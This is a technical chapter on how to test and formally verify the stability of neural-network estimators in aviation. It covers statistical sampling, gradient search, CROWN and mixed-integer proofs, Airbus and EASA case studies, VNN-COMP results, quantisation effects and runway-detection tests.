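Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties could be violated. Random sampling with ten billion samples found no violation for 8 of the 172, whereas splitting found violations for all of them. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for random sampling.

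Splitting's advantage over random sampling depends on how rare violations are. The collision test used 1,000 random steps per copy, or 10 million evaluations per level. Each tenfold drop in probability adds one level to splitting but multiplies the number of evaluations random sampling needs by ten. To observe about 100 violations at these settings, random sampling needs fewer evaluations than splitting down to a probability of roughly one in a million.

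Splitting is unbiased only if the random steps spread the copies properly over the region above each level, and in practice they do so imperfectly. It also needs output changes that vary continuously. An inference model that rounded its height estimate to steps of 0.10 m would produce many identical changes, which the levels could not separate. If no violation exists, the procedure would never end, so Webb and colleagues stop it when the estimate drops below a chosen minimum and report zero. That zero means the estimated rate is below the minimum, but it does not prove that violations are impossible. The procedure could completely miss a narrow spike in the output with no rising slope around it.

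Clopper–Pearson limits do not apply to splitting because its samples descend from one another. In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) instead use splitting as a hypothesis test that accepts a network as locally robust if the estimated failure probability is below a critical level. They derive guarantees that hold for finite sample sizes.

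*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested splitting by estimating how often small language models choose one particular word or word fragment, with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. It applied splitting to the numbers inside the network instead of its inputs. This required fitting a distribution to those numbers, and the estimates were only as good as that fit. When the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat the strongest rival method on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When the scoring penalised underestimates much more heavily, the rival could score better because it tended to overestimate. Underestimates are also the more serious error in a safety case, because they could lead someone to approve an unsafe network.

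In importance sampling, the tester draws noise δ from a distribution q in which failures are common, and weights each failure by p(δ)/q(δ), its true probability density divided by the density used for sampling. Suppose only an altimeter error above 0.50 m causes a violation, and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.10 m. About one error in 3.5 million then exceeds 0.50 m. If the tester samples with a standard deviation of 0.30 m instead, about one in 21 does.

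This works well if q covers every region where failures occur. Arief, Cen and colleagues, who propose a version of the method for autonomous vehicles, warn that rare failures can lead to serious underestimates of risk that are hard to detect. Many inputs make the problem worse. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) considers a network with 784 input pixels but only two layers of 20 neurons. A week of computing found the first 100 points that the method would have to sample around, and there may be many more.

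### Searching for the worst case

A network's gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the output fastest. Projected gradient descent uses it to look for the worst perturbation in the allowed set. Despite the name, the tester here climbs towards larger output changes. The search starts from a random perturbation and repeats the step

δ ← Π(δ + a · sign(∇f(x + δ))),

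where ∇f is the gradient, a is the step size and Π moves any value outside the allowed set back to the nearest permitted one. This looks for the largest rise in the output, and a minus sign in place of the plus looks for the largest fall. Inputs in different units need different step sizes. The tester repeats the search from many starting points, because each run may stop at a peak that is not the highest.

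If the search finds an allowed perturbation that shifts the height estimate by 0.90 m, the network is not locally stable at that input. Anyone can confirm this by running the network with and without the perturbation. The tester should repeat the perturbed run on the inference model, where rounding may have changed the result. Rounding can also make that model's gradient zero almost everywhere, in which case the search has to use the trained model.

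A search that finds no harmful perturbation does not prove that none exists. Zhang and colleagues tested a network whose developers had trained it with emphasis on the most harmful random perturbations. The network still classified 33.45% of the test images correctly after a search using 20 steps of projected gradient descent. AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger searches, found perturbations that made it misclassify all of these images too.

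A tester hardly needs gradient search for a network with only three inputs. A grid with 200 values per input has 8 million points and takes 80 seconds to evaluate at 10 microseconds per point. Gradient search is most useful for images and long series of readings, which have too many possible combinations for a grid.

Search and sampling can also support each other. In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon (2024) use a worst-case search to decide where importance sampling should draw its samples. They acknowledge that the result depends on how effective the search is and that the method cannot handle very large images.

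### Does the worst case matter if the noise is random?

Ordinary sensor noise is not chosen to cause harm, so some researchers argue that worst-case tests are too strict for it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, describes training against worst cases as overly conservative and proposes robustness to most perturbations instead of all. Webb and colleagues similarly consider the frequency of counterexamples more important in testing than the nearest one when inputs arise by chance, though they give priority to the nearest when there is an effective adversary.

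The difference can be very large for images. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several perturbations that changed each pixel by at most 16/255, about 6% of the brightness range. The table gives the results for one network, counting only images it classified correctly without noise.

| Perturbation | Share still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 97.21% |
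| Gaussian random noise | 95.28% |
| Smooth noise, optimised to cause errors | 76.29% |
| Worst-case search (AutoAttack) | 0.00% |

On this evidence, a worst-case result is a very poor estimate of how often independent noise causes errors. But the third row supports the opposing argument. When neighbouring pixels changed together, the failure rate rose from about 3% to 24%, even though the noise was still random and no larger than in the other rows.

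Errors in real sensors often change together. Consider a flawed height estimator that averages its last 50 altimeter readings and doubles any error in the average. If each reading has an independent error spread evenly between −0.525 and 0.525 m, the output shift has a standard deviation of 0.086 m. The 0.80 m tolerance is more than nine standard deviations away, so random testing would practically never find a violation. In the worst case, all 50 readings are 0.525 m too high and the output shifts by 1.05 m. Independent noise is extremely unlikely to cause this, but one badly calibrated altimeter would cause it on every flight. A worst-case search would find it even if the tester had left bias out of the noise model.

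Wang and colleagues optimised their noise rather than measuring it from a real camera, so 24% is not a failure rate to expect in service. It is not an upper limit either, because a search can miss the most harmful noise. When they optimised one noise distribution for all images, 73.25% of the noisy images kept their correct label. Noise optimised for each image separately should do at least as much harm, yet it left 84.17% correct, so that search evidently missed the most harmful distribution.

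There is also some evidence that the two kinds of failure are related. Zhang and colleagues tested networks with random noise of up to 0.12 per pixel, counting only images that each network classified correctly without noise. A conventionally trained network kept the correct label in 47.07% of the noisy versions, one trained on random noise in 70.48%, and one trained on worst cases in 94.85%. However, worst-case training reduced accuracy on clean images from 94.85% to 83.83%. For a height estimator, a comparable loss of accuracy could outweigh the gain in stability.

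A compromise is to search for the most probable failure instead of the largest output change. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) does this for errors in the perceived position of the nearest vehicle, favouring error sequences that are likely under the noise model. The paper treats that model as an upper bound on the sensor's error and argues that any sensor within the bound should be at least as safe as the simulations. This is plausible for the size of the error but not for its pattern over time. In the averaging example, a steady error of 0.45 m breaks the tolerance, while larger errors that fluctuate independently almost never do.

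For the height estimator, the applicant should run both sampling and worst-case search, then ask whether the altimeter could produce each perturbation that the search finds. It could plausibly produce a steady error in every reading. If the applicant rules out rapidly jumping errors by limiting how fast the error can change, that limit has to come from calibration data or the sensor's design. If the applicant sets it just low enough to remove the failures, the test no longer provides evidence of stability.

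## When can stability be proved?

Engineers can prove local stability at individual input points for many networks, including some with hundreds of input variables. If a network has only a few input variables, they can sometimes prove it over a whole region. Such a proof covers every perturbation in the allowed set, including those that sampling and worst-case search would miss. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the target computer rounds its numbers.

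### Bounding the output of a small network

A proof does not need the exact worst case, only a limit on the output change that is within the tolerance. Consider a network with two inputs and two internal neurons:

y = relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂).

The function relu(z), which many networks use, equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. At the reference input (1, 0), both neurons have the value 1, so the output is 0. Suppose noise can change each input by up to 0.1 and the tolerance is 0.3.

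Interval propagation is the simplest way to calculate a limit. It finds the lowest and highest value of every neuron, one layer at a time. Here x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1, so both neurons lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The output therefore lies between 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Because 0.4 is more than 0.3, this method cannot show whether the network is stable.

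The limit is too wide because it combines values that cannot occur together. The first neuron reaches 1.2 only if x₁ is 1.1, and the second falls to 0.8 only if x₁ is 0.9. Keeping the formulas instead of just the ranges avoids this. Both sums are always positive here, so relu leaves them unchanged and

y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂.

The output stays between −0.2 and 0.2, which proves that the network is stable at (1, 0).

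This was easy because neither neuron could switch between zero and a positive value. Where a neuron can switch, a linear relaxation encloses relu between two straight lines. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, does so for a neuron whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u:

αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

It then works backwards through the network, replacing each neuron with one of its lines, until only the inputs remain.

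At the reference input (0.1, 0), with the same noise, both sums lie between −0.1 and 0.3. The upper line is 0.75z + 0.075. Using it for the first neuron, and the lower line with α = 1 for the second, gives

y ≤ 0.75(x₁ + x₂) + 0.075 − (x₁ − x₂) = −0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 0.075.

This is largest at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.1, where it equals 0.25. Choosing α = 0.75 lowers the limit to 0.225. Some tools search for the best slope automatically. The true maximum is 0.2, so the network would be stable with a tolerance of 0.21, but even the best slope could not prove it.

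### Exact answers

An exact method avoids the relaxation by treating each neuron as a switch. For a neuron with input z and output a, a mixed-integer program uses a variable s that must be 0 or 1, together with the constraints

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ us, a ≤ z − l(1 − s).

The constraints force a to equal z when s is 1 and to equal 0 when s is 0. The tester adds the limits on the noise and uses a solver to search for an input that violates the tolerance. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that there is none, the network is stable at that reference input.

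The small network has two switches and therefore four combinations. In each one the output is a linear formula, and the largest change over all four is 0.2. A network with 330 such neurons has up to 2³³⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁹. Solvers avoid trying them all by skipping neurons that cannot switch and discarding whole groups of combinations once a linear relaxation shows they contain no violation. Even so, the time needed can grow very quickly with the number of neurons that can switch.

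The exact method is complete, meaning that it always reaches an answer given enough time. Interval propagation and CROWN are incomplete because they may fail to decide. All three are sound, meaning that they never declare an unstable network stable if the software has no errors.

### Limits on the gain

A bound on the Lipschitz constant, the largest gain in a region, can also prove stability. The easiest bound is the product of the layers' largest gains. If each change is measured by its largest component, the first layer of the small network can double a change, because it adds or subtracts two inputs. The relu function cannot enlarge the change, and the last layer can double it again. The product is 4, so an input change of at most 0.1 changes the output by at most 4 × 0.1 = 0.4.

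The network's true Lipschitz constant is 2, because the changes in the two layers partly cancel. A tester who could prove this would know that noise of 0.1 shifts the output by at most 0.2 at every input.

| Method | Limit on output change at (1, 0) | Limit on output change at (0.1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Product of layer gains | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Linear relaxation, α = 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
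| Linear relaxation, best α | 0.2 | 0.225 |
| Mixed-integer program | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| True Lipschitz constant | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The product is quick to calculate, but its errors multiply. If it overestimates the gain by a factor of two per layer, the result for six layers is 64 times too high. The height estimator can tolerate much less overestimation. Its altimeter error of 0.525 m permits a gain of at most 1.52, and accuracy requires a gain of at least 0.985. A bound more than about 54% too high therefore could not prove any accurate version stable.

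### Airbus's loads-to-stress networks

Ordinary industrial networks are much larger than this example. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) tested networks that estimate the stress in aircraft parts from structural loads. Airbus developed them to replace slow engineering simulations. Maintenance programmes often assume that all the aircraft in a fleet have had similar, demanding use. Faster stress estimates would make it practical to plan maintenance for each aircraft separately.

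Each network had 216 inputs, two layers of 165 ReLU neurons and 81 outputs. The team trained five versions, for between 2 and 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs). All were research prototypes, less mature than the models Airbus was preparing for use.

The perturbation model let every load change by up to 5% of its own value, all at the same time. The tolerance had two zones, which depended on the network's output for the undisturbed loads:

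- Between −10 and 10, the output could change by up to 1.
- Outside that range, it could change by up to 5% of its value.

The team used 1,000 test points drawn from the same distribution as the training data. A test point failed if any of its 81 outputs violated its limit. The team applied three methods, in order of how much computation they needed.

1. A worst-case search by projected gradient descent tried to push each output past its upper and lower limits, using 20 steps per attempt.
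2. CROWN tried to prove stability at the points where the search had found no violation.
3. A mixed-integer solver settled the remaining points, with a time limit of 300 seconds each that it never reached.

The paper reports full figures for two of the five networks.

| | 2-epoch model | 500-epoch model |
|---|---|---|
| Disproved by search | 442 | 448 |
| Proved by CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Proved by the exact solver | 4 | 23 |
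| Time for all three steps | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time for search and exact solver | 19.8 s | 580 s |
| Time for CROWN and exact solver | 267 s | 827 s |
| Time for exact solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

Combining the methods was 16 times faster than using the exact solver alone for the 2-epoch model, and 3.4 times faster for the 500-epoch model. Most of the time saved for the 2-epoch model came from the search, because the solver no longer had to find the violations itself. CROWN made little difference there because the solver starts with its own bounding step, which proved stability for all but four of the stable points. For the 500-epoch model, 23 points took up 307 of the 320 seconds in the solver.

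Run on its own, the exact solver disproved stability at the same number of points as the search, so the search had missed no violations. A tester could not have known this without the proofs. Ducoffe and colleagues also expect that more stable networks may need stronger searches and that proofs for them will take longer.

Longer training did not make the networks more stable. About 44% of the points failed for the 2-epoch model and 45% for the 500-epoch model. Ducoffe and colleagues conclude that developers should make stability part of the training objective, but also suggest examining whether the limits should be looser.

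The limits may explain some of the failures, because even a perfectly accurate network can exceed them. Suppose a stress equals three times one load minus twice another. With loads of 10 and 5, the stress is 30 − 10 = 20 and the tolerance is 1. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the correct stress is 31.5 − 9.5 = 22. An accurate network would report this change of 2 and fail the test. The altimeter example had the same conflict between accuracy and a very strict tolerance.

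The tolerance also drops abruptly where the two zones meet. An output of 10 may change by 1, but an output just above 10 may change by only about 0.5, and the tolerance does not return to 1 until the output reaches 20. This drop is probably one reason the team found violations much more common for outputs above 10.

Another limitation is that the perturbation model makes noise proportional to each load, like a scale error, so a load of zero has no noise. A sensor with a constant bias could therefore cause changes that these proofs do not cover. The methods would work equally well with a fixed allowance added to the 5%, but the results might be quite different.

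The paper's review of earlier research swaps the terms "complete" and "incomplete", but its description of the method uses them correctly.

### The bearing-life estimator

EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace tried out formal methods in a joint project called ForMuLA ("Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance"). EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises their joint report from April 2023. The project examined a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for use in ground maintenance. EASA selected the work to address its objectives on the stability of both the learning algorithm and the trained model.

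The network's inputs are measurements of the bearing's condition at successive times. Besides stability, the requirements include monotonicity. For example, if a wear indicator rises and everything else stays the same, the estimated life should not increase.

Monotonicity can also make stability much easier to prove. If a height estimate never falls as the altimeter reading rises, the largest shift must occur at one end of the error range. The tester then needs to run the network only at the reference reading and at the two ends, 0.525 m below and above it.

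In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) wrote the bearing requirements as linear constraints and checked them with existing software. Their method first attempts a proof by abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes interval propagation, and then uses simulation to look for violations. They report that their numerical results confirm the approach is applicable.

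The original requirements covered the estimator's whole domain. To make the problem manageable, Kirov and colleagues replaced them with local properties at the points of the test data set. They left it to later work to gather evidence that this replacement is feasible and to calculate how much error it introduces. A safety claim for the whole ODD would need both.

Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, published the trained networks and example properties so that others could test their tools on them. The yearly verification competition has adopted these materials. Its latest report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), describes three networks with 400 to 800 inputs. The stability properties change between 2 and 16 of those inputs by 5% to 40%, and the monotonicity properties use shifts of 5% to 20%.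 Other properties require the estimated life to stay in an expected range when the inputs lie in given ranges.

In the 2026 competition, seven tools settled all 62 test problems from this benchmark, proving 45 and disproving 17. The benchmark varies the size of the disturbance to make some problems harder, so the 17 violations can't be used to estimate how often a network would fail in service.

EASA's summary lists scalability as the main challenge and calls for more research on networks with many inputs. The competition results show that several tools can now handle this estimator at individual points. They do not show that it is stable under every realistic disturbance, because each stability property changes at most 16 inputs, which is no more than 4% of them. A badly calibrated sensor would shift all its readings, and the properties do not cover that perturbation.

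### Between the test points

A proof at a test point covers only the perturbations of that point. If a tester proves the height estimator stable at readings of 20 m and 30 m, for errors of up to 0.525 m, the proofs do not show that it is stable at a reading of 25 m.

Placing the points closer together does not solve the problem by itself, even if their error ranges overlap. For example, the proof at 20 m limits how far the output at 20.3 m can differ from the output at 20 m, but stability at 20.3 m depends on how far its output can differ from those of its own neighbours. If two inputs each shift the output by at most 0.80 m from the same reference, their outputs could differ from each other by 1.60 m. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.80 m, the tester would have to prove a limit of 0.40 m at each reference point. No accurate estimator could meet that limit, because its gain must be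 close to 1.

With many inputs, test points also cover almost none of the space. If the allowed perturbations of each Airbus test point spanned a tenth of the range of each of the 216 loads, which is a generous assumption, the 1,000 regions together would fill at most 1,000 × 0.1²¹⁶ of the total volume, or one part in 10²¹³. Real loads are related to one another and occupy only a small part of that volume, so the covered share of realistic cases is larger, but the proofs do not show how large. Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge that their method verifies a finite number of points, not a continuous domain.

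Proofs at random test points can still support a statistical claim. If the team had drawn all 1,000 points independently from the operating distribution and all had passed, it could have claimed with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of inputs were unstable. Each point would provide more evidence than in ordinary sampling, because the proof covers every allowed perturbation of it. But the claim would limit only the overall frequency of unstable inputs, so many inputs in a rare ODD cell could be unstable.

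To cover a whole cell, a tester can divide it into small boxes. For each box, the tool calculates the range of outputs over the box and over a larger box that includes the sensor error. Comparing the highest value of one range with the lowest of the other gives a limit on how far sensor error can shift the output from its value at any reference input in the box.

For the height estimator, each box could span 0.10 m of altimeter reading, 0.5° of pitch and 0.5 m/s of vertical speed. Covering the ODD would need about 600 × 30 × 12 = 216,000 boxes. In an accurate estimator, sensor error contributes up to 0.525 m to the calculated shift, the box's altimeter span adds 0.10 m, and its pitch span adds up to 0.09 m. The total of about 0.72 m is below the tolerance of 0.80 m. If each box took a hundredth of a second, the proof would take 36 minutes. Surfaces with different noise would require separate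 runs.

A more direct method gives the solver two copies of the network, one with the reference input and one with the noisy input, and lets the reference input vary over the whole box. The size of the box then doesn't count as part of the shift, so the boxes can be larger, but the solver has to handle twice as many neurons.

Dividing the input space into boxes is impractical for networks with hundreds of independent inputs. Cutting each of Airbus's 216 input ranges in half would create 2²¹⁶ boxes, or about 10⁶⁵. Tools can reduce the number by splitting only where their bounds are too loose, but this isn't guaranteed to be enough.

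The competition includes some proofs over whole regions, all for networks with few inputs. Each network in ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance family, has five inputs and 300 neurons. The properties to be proved restrict the advice a network may give over a region of encounters. Some of these problems originally took days to settle or went unsolved. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and a tool called PyRAT needed less than 3 seconds for each of the first 46.

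In another benchmark, tools must prove or disprove safety properties over the full range of states of a controlled machine with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12 problems, proving six and disproving six. These results show that tools can cover a continuous region when it has few dimensions, although the properties are not stability requirements of the kind in LM-12.

Cofer (2023), at Collins Aerospace, reached a similar view in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. For now, his slides limit the most safety-critical uses to small networks or simple ODDs, with a few well-defined sensor values that each have a minimum and maximum. They exclude images. In *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, Clavière, also at Collins Aerospace, describes a formal way to bound a network's errors on unseen inputs. This method addresses accuracy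 between the data points, so an applicant would still need to prove stability.

### What current tools can settle

VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verification tools, began in 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

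A tool called α,β-CROWN won the VNN-COMP verification competition in 2025 and 2026. It extends CROWN by choosing better slopes and splitting the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 1,566.9 points out of 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2. In 2026 it scored 2,344.0 out of 2,400. The two years' scores are not directly comparable because the number of regular benchmarks rose from 16 to 24.

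In 2026 α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, or 94%. Its success varied considerably between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Proved | Disproved | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Bearing life | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Hard cases from networks trained for provable stability | Images | 27 | 11 | 22 |
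| VGG16 image classifier | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The number of neurons that can switch on or off within the allowed perturbations matters more. VGG16 has 138 million parameters, yet the tool proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allowed changes to only a few pixels. It could not settle a fifth of the problems for the smaller CIFAR-100 networks, partly because the benchmark's creators had removed the cases that basic CROWN could already prove.

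Even SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, settled 1,551 of the regular problems (46%). It runs a gradient search and then CROWN with fixed and optimised slopes, which is similar to the first two steps of the Airbus method. An applicant could start with something like this and use a more powerful tool for the remaining problems.

Gradient search missed nothing in Airbus's study but did badly on a benchmark deliberately designed to hide counterexamples from such methods. SuperSimple found none of the hidden counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

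Verification tools can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one each for α,β-CROWN and CORA. A new tool, Agate, had 955, which its developer attributes partly to a late programming error that corrupted its counterexamples. A corrupted counterexample is easy to detect by running the network on it. A false proof is more dangerous because it can go unnoticed if nobody finds a violation.

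In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in a benchmark of image networks, while no other tool proved more than 123. The benchmark's creators had removed problems with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound tools. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but its score alone cannot confirm that.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 regular problems without a recorded error. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. A tool with good competition results can still contain errors, however its developers wrote it, so an applicant should confirm important proofs with a second tool that uses different code. The organisers want to eventually require tools to output proofs that separate software can check.

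### From the proved model to the inference model

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so they round the result of nearly every calculation. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Many verification tools model the network in exact arithmetic, so their proofs may not hold for the network as it runs with rounding if the output comes very close to the limit.

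In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples violated a property on the computer that found them but not on the organisers' computer. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice, first with no tolerance and then accepting counterexamples that missed the limit by no more than one millionth.

| Tool | Incorrect results, no tolerance | Incorrect results, tolerance of one millionth |
|---|---|---|
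| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

When more counterexamples were accepted, they contradicted more claims of proof. One of the tools, SobolBox, estimates output ranges from samples, and its developer describes its proofs as unsound. For the other four tools, the number of incorrect results still rose from 7 to 58. Kaulen and colleagues do not show that all of these proofs were mathematically wrong. A property can hold in exact arithmetic but fail by less than a millionth on a computer.

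The organisers changed the rules in 2026 and now run every counterexample with fixed software on a standard processor, allowing no tolerance on its inputs. If the output misses the limit by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these rules make the scoring repeatable but do not settle which answer is right in borderline cases.

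For a height estimator with a tolerance of 0.80 m, a difference of 0.0001 m is negligible. The applicant can allow for rounding error by proving a slightly stricter limit, such as 0.799 m, and showing that rounding never changes an output by more than 0.0005 m. Some tools account for rounding in their proofs. PyRAT's developers claim that it does so when run on an ordinary processor, but do not claim this for graphics processors.

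Quantisation can cause much larger differences. It rounds a network's numbers to a small set of values, which saves memory and time on the target computer. An 8-bit output has 256 values, so over a range of 60 m each step is 0.235 m. If a proof limits the trained model's shift to 0.60 m, rounding the output alone could increase the shift to three steps, or 0.71 m, and rounding inside the network could increase it further.

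The small network shows how a proof for a trained model can fail to cover its quantised version. Suppose the inference model rounds the value of each neuron to the nearest multiple of 0.4, which is far coarser than any sensible design. At the input (1, 0.1), the neurons change from 1.1 and 0.9 to 1.2 and 0.8, so the output is 0.4. At the reference input, both neurons round to the same value, so the output is 0. The shift of 0.4 exceeds the tolerance of 0.3, although the proof that the trained model's output shifts by at most 0.2 remains correct.

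By the earlier rule, conversion adds at most 2τ to the shift. The proof leaves a margin of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the conversion error τ may be at most 0.05. Rounding two neurons to steps of size q changes the output by at most q/2 + q/2 = q, so any step size up to 0.05 preserves stability without a new proof.

A tool can also analyse the quantised network directly, but coarse quantisation makes this harder. The 2026 competition included traffic-sign classifiers in which many internal numbers can only be −1 or 1. No tool proved any of the 45 properties for these classifiers, and the best tool disproved 36 and left 9 unsettled. These networks are an extreme case, so the result does not show that 8-bit networks are equally difficult.

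Other recent work treats quantisation as a perturbation of the network's own numbers. According to Ladner and colleagues, the latest version of the NNV tool can verify networks whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, vary within set limits. If the rounded value of every weight falls within those limits, one proof could cover both the trained model and a version with rounded weights. The proof would cover rounding during the calculation only if the tool also included it.

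If the ODD is very small, the tester may not need a formal tool for the inference model. Cofer's options for simple systems include rounding the inputs and testing the ODD at high resolution. If the altimeter reports heights in steps of 0.05 m, and the other two inputs come in steps of 0.1° and 0.1 m/s, the height estimator has 1,201 × 151 × 61, or about 11 million, possible inputs within the ODD. At 10 microseconds each, the target computer could evaluate them all in under two minutes. Including noisy readings just outside the limits would take slightly longer. The tester would then compare the outputs for all pairs of altimeter readings up to 0.525 m apart.

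That comparison would prove stability for every input the inference model can receive, including the effects of its rounding. It is feasible only because the network has three inputs and no memory. An estimator that used the last 50 altimeter readings would have 1,201⁵⁰ possible inputs from the altimeter alone.

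## What have tests of learned estimators found?

Noise and other input disturbances make most learned estimators less accurate, but how much accuracy they lose depends heavily on the kind of disturbance. In one test of a runway detector, strong Gaussian noise raised the share of images with errors from 20% to 82%, while strong fog raised it only to 29%. Most published tests compare the output for a disturbed input with the true value, so they measure robustness more than stability. Few report results by operating condition.

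### Finding the runway

Camera-based landing systems first detect the runway in an image, then use it to estimate the aircraft's position. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested the detection step with YOLOv5-n, a small network that draws boxes around objects. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways.

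An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a false box. To be correct, a box had to overlap the true one by at least 70% of the total area the two covered. By this strict standard, 20.2% of the undisturbed images had errors. Dario and colleagues then applied five disturbances to every image, each at three severities.

| Disturbance | Errors, small | Errors, medium | Errors, large |
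|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 31.9% | 60.0% | 81.6% |
| Defocus blur | 24.6% | 42.1% | 61.6% |
| Brightness | 28.1% | 45.1% | 60.5% |
| Frosted blur | 27.2% | 38.6% | 40.7% |
| Fog | 24.2% | 26.1% | 29.3% |

The severities are settings in image-processing software, so "large" fog need not be equivalent to "large" noise. The table therefore does not show that the detector would perform better in real fog than with real camera noise. The study's ODD also excludes fog, because it requires clear daylight and no adverse weather, but cameras produce noise even on clear days.

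The number of images makes the results look more precise than they are. If all 2,212 images were independent, the 95% margin of error around 20.2% would be about 1.7 percentage points. If all the images of each runway passed or failed together, there would be only 79 independent cases, and the margin would be about 9 points.

Net error rates can also understate instability. A small amount of fog raised the error rate by 4 percentage points, but it could have made the estimates wrong for 8% of the images and, by chance, corrected them for 4%. A stability test would compare the boxes estimated with and without fog for each image and count every large shift.

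Dario and colleagues did not divide their results for disturbed images by distance or viewing angle. On undisturbed images, they tested a monitor that rejects those taken from outside the ODD's range of positions and angles. Their figures imply an error rate of 22% for the rejected images and 20% for the others, so leaving this range made little difference to the error rate, though the same might not be true of noisy images.

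### From runway corners to aircraft position

A detector's errors affect every later step. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes a typical system, which detects a box around the runway, cuts it out of the image, locates the runway's corners and calculates the aircraft's position from them. A badly placed box can cut off a corner used in that calculation.

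Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, measured position errors directly. Their network, YOLOv8-Pose, finds the four runway corners, and a geometric solver converts these into a position. On 1,000 undisturbed images, the median position error was 201 m, or 5.9%. When the solver received the true corner positions instead, the median fell to 70 m, so the network's corner errors probably caused most of the difference.

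Small errors in the image can cause large errors in estimated distance, especially far from the runway. Suppose a runway is 45 m wide and the camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels. From 3 km away, the runway is 45 × 2,000 / 3,000 = 30 pixels wide, so a one-pixel error in its width changes the estimated distance by about a thirtieth, or 100 m. From 1 km away, the runway is 90 pixels wide, and the same error changes the estimate by only 11 m. The distance error grows with the square of the distance, so an applicant learns little from a single score for the whole approach. A solver that also uses the runway's length may do better, but the applicant still needs separate results for each distance band.

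Theau and Ducoffe ran the disturbed tests on 100 images, varying the camera's roll by up to 30°, alone or together with the contrast. They argue that these changes represent flight better than independent noise on each pixel. They set the safety limit at a position error of 1,000 m, about five times the undisturbed median. Tests with a limit this loose can reveal gross failures but could not support a stability claim for landing.

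They also found that gradient search often did worse than random sampling at finding large position errors. But gradient search missed no violations in Airbus's loads-to-stress study, so a method that works on one estimator may not work on another. Theau and Ducoffe instead divided the range of roll and contrast into boxes and kept splitting those that might contain the worst case. This ruled out more than 80% of the range within ten rounds.

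The method is guaranteed to approach the worst case eventually only if the position error changes continuously. The system uses whichever detected object has the highest confidence score, so a disturbance that gives another object the highest score makes the estimated position jump and breaks this condition. Theau and Ducoffe assume that no such switch occurs, and they exclude sideways shifts of the image for this reason.

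### The MLEAP trials

The MLEAP Consortium tested how noise affects a network that detects aircraft dents in photographs. On undisturbed images, the network's average precision, a score that accounts for both missed dents and false alarms, was 54% for one class of dent and 69% for the other. The consortium then disturbed 522 test images with Gaussian noise, blur and extra brightness, mostly at nine severities, and reported the results largely as graphs.

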